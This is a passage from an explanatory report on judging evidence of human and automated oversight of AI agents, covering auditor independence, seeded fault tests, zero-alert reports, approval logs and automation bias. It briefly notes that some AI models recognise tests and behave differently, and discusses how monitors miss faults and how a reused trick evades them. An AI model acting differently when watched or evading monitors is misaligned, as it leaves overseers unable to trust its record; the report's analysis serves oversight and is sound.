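The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at treated factories when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks alone would do little if a factory could still hire the most lenient auditor, and an assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. A company that copies only the back-checks should therefore not expect the same results.

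### Grading the independence of an AI auditor

A further problem is that the auditor may itself be an AI agent with the same blind spots as the system it audits. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| What the grade measures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays |
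| Substrate: which AI components the auditor shares with the audited agent | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | A different model version, with shared tools, guardrails or hosting | A different vendor, model family and tools | No shared trained component, and a separate path to the data |
| Evidence: who could alter the records undetected | Anyone, since the evidence is the agent's own account | The operator or provider, who controls the logs | Nobody after the record is signed and outsiders have witnessed the log | Nobody even beforehand, because protected hardware proves which code made the record |

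An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor (3) but the auditor uses the audited agent's own model (0) and relies on the agent's account of itself (0), the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only the weakest point.

The old Gujarat system would score 2 on the scale for control of the auditor, because factories paid the outside firms that audited them. The new system would probably score 3, and the TSA's local testers would score 1 at best.

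Shared components matter because they can lead an agent and its auditor to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander take a ρ of about 0.44 from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. At that correlation, both miss about 5% of faults, five times as many as if their misses were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a correlation among AI judges that score text may not apply to audits.

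They also model an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. In two of the four fault types, this team detects and reports 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed, and in the other two, none. An external firm that uses the same model family does only slightly better in its worst fault type, at 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different AI components and the best evidence reaches 51.6%. These figures depend on assumed values, and changing two of the assumptions moves the 5.9% to anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The comparison still gives a plausible reason not to equate external audits with independent ones.

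The grades do not measure the quality of an audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a badly designed audit with a high grade yields only "well-attested irrelevance". To measure how many faults auditors catch, they propose a seeded test, in which AI auditors with different substrate grades look for faults planted in agents.

In one existing test of roughly this form, a company that sells verification tools ran 2,940 evaluations on its checker, using 60 cases and four families of fault. The company also ran 60 clean cases, and the checker raised no false alarms. But the company was testing its own product, and none of the faults involved an AI agent that had received malicious instructions.

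### Objections to planted faults

The planted faults may be too artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake threat images from their airport. They judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had used a bag. So the problem is partly fixable, and a company can start by asking its own reviewers which planted cases look fake. It also needs to choose faults that matter. GAO found in 2019 that the TSA had picked some covert-test scenarios by professional judgement instead of by assessing risk.

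Former TSA head John Pistole made the opposite complaint, that the tests were too hard. Good Morning America's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* quotes him calling the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. The objection is fair for tests by insiders, but it does not explain the 2015 results. Roth told Congress that the auditors who ran those tests had no specialised background or training.

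Reviewers can also learn to recognise the test. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. At the European airport, scores on fake images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening rather than familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more when the average score approaches 90%, starting with the easiest images. A company could retire any planted refund that nearly every reviewer catches.

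Planting faults may change the detection rate it is meant to measure. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so a reviewer who sees a planted fault every day may be more alert than one who sees a real fault once a year. This is a benefit while the test continues, and airports use fake images partly for this reason. But if a company tests for one month and then stops, the detection rate may not stay the same.

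Cost is a weaker objection to testing software controls than to testing factories. In Gujarat, the fee for an honest audit was nearly double what factories had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Sixty planted refunds add only 3% to the reviewers' workload, although someone has to design them well. The number of planted refunds needed grows quickly if the company wants a separate rate for each reviewer or type of fault.

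The most serious practical risk is that a planted action goes through. A fake gun exists only on a screen, but a bad refund that a reviewer approves could move real money. The tester can send the payment to an account that the company controls, or have the software cancel it after the reviewer decides. The company should test irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, on a copy. The tester should check these precautions before planting anything dangerous, although each one makes the test slightly less like normal operation. After the test, the company also has to mark the planted events in its log, or its next compliance report will count them as real violations and catches.

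Testing controls helps only if someone acts on the results. GAO found in 2016 that TSA headquarters neither required local directors to carry out the recommendations from its covert tests nor tracked whether they had. In November 2025, the inspector general completed a later audit that used covert tests and found serious vulnerabilities in airport screening, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. By March 2026, the TSA had not said whether it agreed with the findings. The Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

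## What a large count or a zero can prove

A company that reports 10,000 logged events, or no violations, hopes to convince readers that it oversees its AI system properly. The more likely the company would have been to get the same number with bad oversight, the less that number should persuade them.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

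LR = P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1.

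Suppose a reader sees a 50% chance that a competent person can stop the refund agent in time, and the company tests this claim with a surprise drill. Suppose also that the operator would pass 90% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time, by luck, if it were false. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and raises the reader's belief from 50% to 82%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and lowers it from 50% to 11%.

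Suppose instead that the company reports that its log gained 10,000 events last month. A busy agent produces about that many whether or not anyone is watching. Perhaps careful companies are slightly better at keeping their recorders running, so the probability of such a count is 95% with good oversight and 90% with bad. The ratio is 1.06, and the reader's belief rises from 50% to 51%. These probabilities are invented, but any two that are close together would barely change the reader's belief. A large count could even be evidence of bad oversight, since an operator who often stops the agent would have a shorter log.

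The same 10,000 events are excellent evidence that the recorder ran. If it had been switched off, the chance of finding that many entries might be 0.1%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 950, which raises a reader's confidence that the recorder ran from 50% to 99.9%. So people who praise logs and people who distrust them can both be right about the same count if they are judging different claims.

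### Why more events may not help

Many events that each support the claim slightly can together support it strongly. If the events are independent of each other, both when the claim is true and when it is false, their likelihood ratios multiply. A thousand such events with a ratio of 1.01 each have a combined ratio of about 21,000.

An observation that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand such observations have a combined ratio of 1. Log entries are also rarely independent, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied. If the first 100 of 10,000 entries convince a reader that the recorder was on, the other 9,900 add almost nothing on that question.

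The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard for US public companies, distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, but more of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". The international standard, ISA 500, is slightly softer. In the Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), more evidence "may not compensate for its poor quality".

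Both standards are about financial statements, but their reasoning also applies to AI logs. Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor's procedure tests the control directly. Counting an agent's events directly tests the recorder but hardly tests the overseer. ISA 500 adds that consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than items considered individually. A staff rota and a drill result therefore add more to a log than another month of entries would.

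The wording of the international rule, ISA 500, may change. The IAASB, which writes the international standards, proposed revisions in August and aims to publish the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, 2026).

A large count can be irrelevant. *Prove EU AI Act control of your Microsoft 365 and AI estate*, a page from the software vendor Rencore, includes a sample "compliance summary" for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It gives a score of 75%, based on 2,652 compliant items and 874 policy violations, 865 of them of medium severity. Elsewhere on the page, the samples list 821 medium-severity violations of a policy called "Copilot adoption opportunity", which apparently flags employees who could be using Copilot but aren't. If these 821 are among the 865, as seems likely, a company with these results could raise its score from 75% to 98% by getting more people to use Copilot, without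 improving its oversight.

### Absence of evidence

A report of no violations seems more relevant to compliance than a count of events because it is about violations, but a monitor may also report none because it failed to detect them.

When a trial finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, medical researchers often wrongly conclude that the treatments work equally well. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared octreotide and sclerotherapy for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. With so few, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective,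 although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The trial had a 95% chance of finding nothing significant if the treatments differed by that amount. It had the same chance if they were equally good, because the usual threshold for significance allows false positives 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the "negative" result was no evidence that the treatments were equal. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have had a ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5.

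Adding up negative results can be just as misleading. Altman and Bland cite an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five trials found a statistically significant effect, so a simple tally would have counted 19 against the drugs. Combined, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of streptokinase because most of the individual trials weren't significant.

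Their title is a useful warning, but it goes too far as a general rule. A shopkeeper who looks in the till and sees no banknotes has excellent evidence that it contains none. If a search could have found something, finding nothing is at least slight evidence that nothing is there. The more likely the search was to find something if it was there, the stronger that evidence is.

Logs can be strong evidence for some narrow claims. If a search of a complete and accurate log finds no unapproved refunds above $100, that is close to proof that there were none. The same result is much weaker evidence that the agent was never tricked into paying a smaller refund, because such a payment may look like any other.

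### The chance of no alerts

Suppose n violations occur and a monitor has a detection rate of d, so it misses any given violation with probability 1 − d. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all of them is

P(no alerts) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If there were no violations and the monitor never raises false alarms, the probability of no alerts is 1. The likelihood ratio for "no violations" against "n violations" is therefore 1/(1 − d)ⁿ. The table starts from even odds between the two possibilities.

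| Detection rate | Chance of no alerts after 1 violation | Belief in "none" rather than 1 | Chance of no alerts after 10 violations | Belief in "none" rather than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 51% | 60% | 63% |
| 25% | 75% | 57% | 6% | 95% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% | About 1 in a million | Over 99.9% |

With a detection rate of 5%, a month without alerts is weak evidence even against as many as ten violations. A reader who initially saw a 10% chance that there were no violations would raise it to only 16%. With a detection rate of 75%, a month without alerts practically rules out ten violations, as long as the assumptions hold.

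A single violation is much harder to rule out. Even the monitor that catches 75% of violations leaves a 20% chance that one occurred. That may not matter if the violation is a wrong $90 refund, but it matters a great deal if it is deleting a customer database.

A log of catches doesn't include the misses, so the company needs a seeded test or something similar to measure the detection rate. Readers need that rate to interpret a report of zero catches.

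The formula also assumes that each miss is independent, which is often false. Suppose a monitor always catches three quarters of the known tricks for stealing refunds and never catches the rest, so its average detection rate is 75%. A thief who finds a trick that works will probably use it again. If all ten violations use the same randomly chosen trick, the chance of no alerts is 25% rather than one in a million, and a month without alerts raises the probability of no violations from 50% to only 80%.

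When a monitor regularly raises false alarms, a count of zero can be better evidence that the monitor is broken than that the AI behaved well. If a working monitor raises an average of five false alarms a week, at random times, the probability of a week without any alerts is about 0.7%. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the monitor was switched off should raise that estimate to about 60% after a week with no alerts. Auditors can also treat missing information as evidence under ISA 500, for instance when managers refuse to confirm something the auditor has asked them to confirm.

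### The rule of three

Companies often want to know how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been recorded, and surgeons have the same question when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30.

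The 3 comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, and at any higher rate a clean record would be even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If an agent makes 10,000 refunds without a recorded failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%, or 3 failures in 10,000. This assumes that the company would have noticed every failure. If it notices only a share d of them, the rate of noticed failures is p × d, where p is the true failure rate, and the upper limit on p after n refunds becomes 3/(n × d). With a detection rate of 5%, the upper limit from the same log is 0.6%, or 60 failures in 10,000.

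With 200,000 clean refunds, a company that notices 5% of failures could get the limit back down to 0.03%. A larger count can therefore make up for a weak monitor, but only if the company knows the detection rate and the rate is the same for every kind of failure. If the monitor can never catch a certain kind, no number of clean refunds will put a limit on how often it happens.

The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains in a textbook's review of the method. AI agents can easily violate both conditions. Suppose the 10,000 refunds were spread across 100 shops, each with its own returns policy, and the agent gets either all of a shop's refunds right or all of them wrong. The company then has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit is 3%. If the developer replaced the underlying model halfway through the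 month, the refunds made before the change are weak evidence about the new model.

The clean events also have to resemble the ones the company cares about. Ten thousand clean refunds in a quiet month are weak evidence of how the agent will behave when criminals start targeting it. Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean test record may not represent their behaviour in normal use. The auditing standard AS 1105 similarly warns that being observed can affect how staff carry out a procedure.

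Some statisticians object that the rule ignores what people already know about the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining that knowledge with the new data. For example, after 100 clean refunds the rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. If dozens of similar agents have failed about 0.1% of the time, hardly anyone would expect this one to fail 3% of the time.

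Using the upper limit as an estimate can also lead to bad decisions. A company might keep an old agent with a known failure rate of 1% because a new one, with 100 clean refunds, "could be as bad as 3%". That compares an estimate for one agent with a pessimistic limit for the other. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about mixing methods this way, and adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

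Both criticisms are right about decisions inside a company. But when a company is trying to convince a regulator, its prior information is often what is in dispute. An outsider can check the rule of three without accepting the company's opinion of its own agent. The company can still use prior information if it publishes the source and shows how much the result depends on that information.

### Two weeks without a session

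Rencore's page includes a sample report with a table of Copilot sessions for five calendar weeks in the summer of 2026: 221, 618, 416, 0 and 0, for a total of 1,255. Each zero could mean several things. Rencore offers such reports as "exportable evidence" under Article 26(12) of the AI Act, which requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities.

The two zeros are for the weeks of 13 and 20 July, and there are at least three possible explanations:

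- Nobody used Copilot. This would be a sudden change after 416 sessions the week before, but the company might have closed for the summer.
- People used Copilot and the software did not capture it, perhaps because a connection had failed or a permission had expired.
- The weeks had not happened yet when someone created the report. The 416 might then be an incomplete figure too.

Each explanation predicts the two zeros almost perfectly, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1, and the table cannot help an authority choose between them. The report's date would show whether the weeks had ended when it was produced. Microsoft's usage records could then help distinguish a summer closure from a failed connection.

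This is a sample on a marketing page, so the numbers may be invented, and Rencore acknowledges that no tool makes a company compliant on its own. But the flaw would be serious in a real report. The software could avoid it by leaving future weeks blank, printing "no data" when a connection is down, and printing zero only for weeks when it could count sessions and found none. To check the connection, an employee could start one test session a day. A week with seven test sessions and no others would be good evidence that nobody else had used Copilot, at least through that connection.

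### Few complaints in New York

New York City has made a similar mistake with complaints. Under its Local Law 144, employers who use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require such audits for commercial products. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, relying mainly on complaints.

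The department has received very few complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company, puts the number at two in two years. This could mean that employers mostly obey the law or that complaints don't reach the department. The New York State Comptroller tested the second possibility in an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city also did not record most of the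 test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The IT company's post gives the count as 12 calls, three of which reached the department. With so few calls, the share that gets through could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%.

The calls tested only the last step in making a complaint. Before calling, a candidate has to realise that an employer used a tool, know about the law and decide to complain. Candidates are less likely to realise this if the employer breaks the law by not notifying them. If one violation in ten led to a call and a quarter of calls reached the department, it would hear about 2.5% of violations. Even with 100 violations, it would receive two complaints or fewer more than half the time. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and people can also complain online, though the Comptroller found those instructions unclear. But if the detection rate is anywhere near this low, two complaints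 are only weak evidence that employers obey the law.

The department's own checks were not much better at finding problems. It reviewed bias audits published by 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit, so they could not show how many others had ignored the law completely.

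The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim may be true, but Altman and Bland recommend asking whether "no evidence" means that there is no information, and in this case there was little. The Comptroller's findings do not prove widespread non-compliance either, since the 17 issues were only potential violations and the 32 companies were not a random sample of employers.

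The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of bias audits. These changes should raise its detection rate. But it declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up ways to look for violations nobody has complained about. If complaints increase after the hotline improves, the department will struggle to tell whether employers are committing more violations or more of the existing ones are being reported.

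## Whether logged approvals show human oversight

A logged approval, unlike a count of zero complaints, records something a person appears to have done. Many AI agents wait for someone to click "approve" before they take a risky action, and each click adds a log entry such as "refund of $240 approved by j.smith, 14:02". Some developers treat these entries as proof of human oversight. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a platform for governing AI systems, presents its review records as putting Article 14 into practice by "creating a link between an automated decision and the human who approved it".

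Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, and a name linked to an approval is weak evidence that the person had those abilities. The approval counts as oversight only if five things are true of j.smith.

| Fact | What a log can record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A person was present | Which account approved the refund, and when | Whether j.smith, a colleague with the password or a script used the account |
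| The person saw the relevant information | What the software displayed | Whether the person read it, and whether it left out anything important |
| The person had time | How long the case was open before the click | Whether the person spent that time on this case |
| The person had authority to refuse | Whether the "reject" button worked and the refund was still reversible | Whether managers would have accepted a refusal |
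| The person exercised judgment | The decision, and any reason the person typed | Whether the person would have refused a bad refund |

With secure personal logins, a log can show more or less directly that a reviewer was present and how much time they had. It can only suggest that they took in the information and had real authority. A single approval cannot show whether they used judgment, because careful and careless reviewers leave the same entry when the refund is fine.

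Many systems don't record who the reviewer was. In the company that *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied, the logs identified the customer organisation using the AI but not the individual overseer. Recording the individual would require changes to the login and logging systems and might conflict with data privacy. Kainan and Hershman's proposed format for agent sessions has an optional reviewer field, which holds a login or email address. Their sample values give the same address for the reviewer and the accountable owner, so the sample record doesn't show that a second person was involved.

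Some of the missing facts cannot be recovered later. One commenter in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a thread on the European Commission's forum, points out that what a reviewer saw and whether intervention was still possible exist only at the moment of decision. A reviewer's authority is easier to document, but that record is usually kept outside the log. Sharma, who has assessed about a dozen organisations, writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. Sharma would ask instead for the named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route.

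### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Recording how long approvals take can change what they seem to prove. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatches to the doctors to deny. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

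Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of review in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

A log of signatures would have shown that a licensed doctor signed every denial. The timing is strong evidence that the doctors did not review the claims individually, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But it does not prove that the denials were wrong, because an accurate list could produce correct denials without a doctor's review.

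At least one denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the other denials were correct.

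Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also called the claim that doctors could reject cases without examining them "incorrect", but it declined to answer further questions and left the 1.2 seconds unexplained. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team designed the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX cases. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members have since sued, alleging that the company broke California's rules on thorough, fair and objective reviews.

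### Approving an agent's requests

Approval rates are harder to interpret than a review time of 1.2 seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Both Anthropic posts promote auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions instead of the user.

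Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without looking. That may be true, but most commands are safe, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex, although they may find more to dislike in a plan than in a command.

Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. A real deployment would have logged each of those 910 clicks as a human approval. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous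 commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it found that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The developer Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode would not have stopped the other 11%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

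An entry marked "approved" may come from the classifier or from a rule that someone wrote earlier, as with the automatic $100 refund limit. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking.

People can oversee an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. If so, a count of approvals would underrate the oversight of experienced users. A count of interruptions would also be an imperfect measure of oversight,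 since 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Good information and bad judgment

Even a reviewer who reads everything can trust the AI too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

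In 48 of those decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When the doctors thought that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The doctors' ratings were also not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more plausible in other ways too. Still, a log of the study would look like strong evidence of oversight, because it would show that the doctors had the sources in front of them and rated them, even in the 15 cases where they gave up a correct answer.

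A reported rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator, so a company could truthfully publish a low rate by counting all decisions, including those in which the bias could not occur. In the same study, the doctors gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its errors.

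Other experiments have found both larger and smaller effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of 27 radiologists in which the most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judging tissue samples dropped a correct assessment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

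In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the system fails to flag, which is a large part of an overseer's job.

Reviewers with expertise in the task seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools but appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.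 A company therefore can't assume that the rate of bias in someone else's experiment applies to its own reviewers. It has to measure theirs, for example by planting known faults in their queue.

### What an override count can prove

Companies sometimes offer overrides as evidence that reviewers exercise judgment, since a reviewer who rejects an AI decision has at least disagreed with it. Suppose reviewers check 4,000 decisions and override 20. If 2% of the decisions were wrong, the reviewers caught at most 20 of the 80 errors. The same 20 overrides could include every error if only 0.5% of the decisions were wrong.

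| True error rate | Wrong decisions | Largest share the reviewers could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 100% |
| 2% | 80 | 25% |
| 5% | 200 | 10% |

Without the true error rate, a reader cannot tell whether the system was accurate and the reviewers excellent, or the system was poor and the reviewers missed most of its errors. The shares in the table are maximums, because reviewers can also override correct decisions. If the error rate was 2% and 8 of the 20 overrides were mistakes, the reviewers caught only 12 of the 80 errors (15%) and reversed eight correct decisions.

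A company can estimate the error rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of the decisions without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Suppose they check 400 of the 4,000 and find that the AI was wrong in eight. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%, or 40 to 160 errors in total. The reviewers therefore caught at most 13% to 50% of the errors, depending on the true number. Even this wide range is enough to reject the claim that they caught nearly all of them.

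The experts must be able to recognise the errors, which is easier for a duplicate refund than for a hiring decision. If they miss the same errors as the first reviewers, the estimated error rate will be too low and the reviewers will seem more accurate than they are.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, as a result, requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the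 employee who was supposed to catch the error.

The case fits the argument well, although Cigna is a private company and PXDX was a fairly simple matching program. State rules required a doctor's review, and the doctors' signatures made automatic denials look like medical decisions. The letter to the patient with the vitamin D deficiency carried the name of a doctor who had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Green also notes in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

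Doctors using AI did better than doctors working alone in the study by Chanda and colleagues. This shows that the AI helped the doctors, not that the doctors were good at overseeing it. On the 192 questions for which the study reports the AI's own accuracy by citation support, the AI was right about 88% of the time, compared with 83% for doctors using it across all their decisions. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the doctors made the results worse, but they do suggest that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically reduce errors.

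Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the humans. Public review is hard to apply to private companies, but they could still meet the demand for evidence by testing their reviewers before launch, when poor results can still change the design, instead of collecting their approvals afterwards.

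### A fuller record of human review

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes recording more about the interaction itself. Ordinary logs cover system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI work together, for example when nobody knows who is responsible for a decision or a reviewer never really reviews it. It calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes a minimum record with six items. For software that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

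- **Authority transitions:** the software hands its shortlist to a recruiter, who now has the power to decide.
- **Declared and observed role:** the company describes the ranking as advice, but recruiters have accepted every ranking for six months.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** the recruiter was supposed to check the rejected applicants, and either did so or skipped the step.
- **Repair episodes:** the recruiter noticed that the software had misread a degree and corrected it.
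- **Grounding signals:** the recruiter compared the software's summary with the original CV.
- **Final decision ownership:** a named manager took responsibility for the rejection.

The comparison of declared and observed roles is probably the most useful item, because it could reveal that a system described as an adviser is making the decisions. Interpreting it still requires the system's true error rate, since recruiters might accept every ranking because every ranking is good. A checkpoint entry that records only a click may also show no more oversight than any other approval.

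The paper compares the proposal with other schemes for governing agents and applies it to two cases, an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In *Moffatt*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger about discounted fares. These cases illustrate the proposal but don't test it. Testing it would mean giving investigators ordinary logs for some reviews and the fuller record for others, then measuring how well they could tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

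The paper also makes a debatable legal claim that ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and high-risk AI work together. That article requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. The proposal makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

### Useful signals and how they fail

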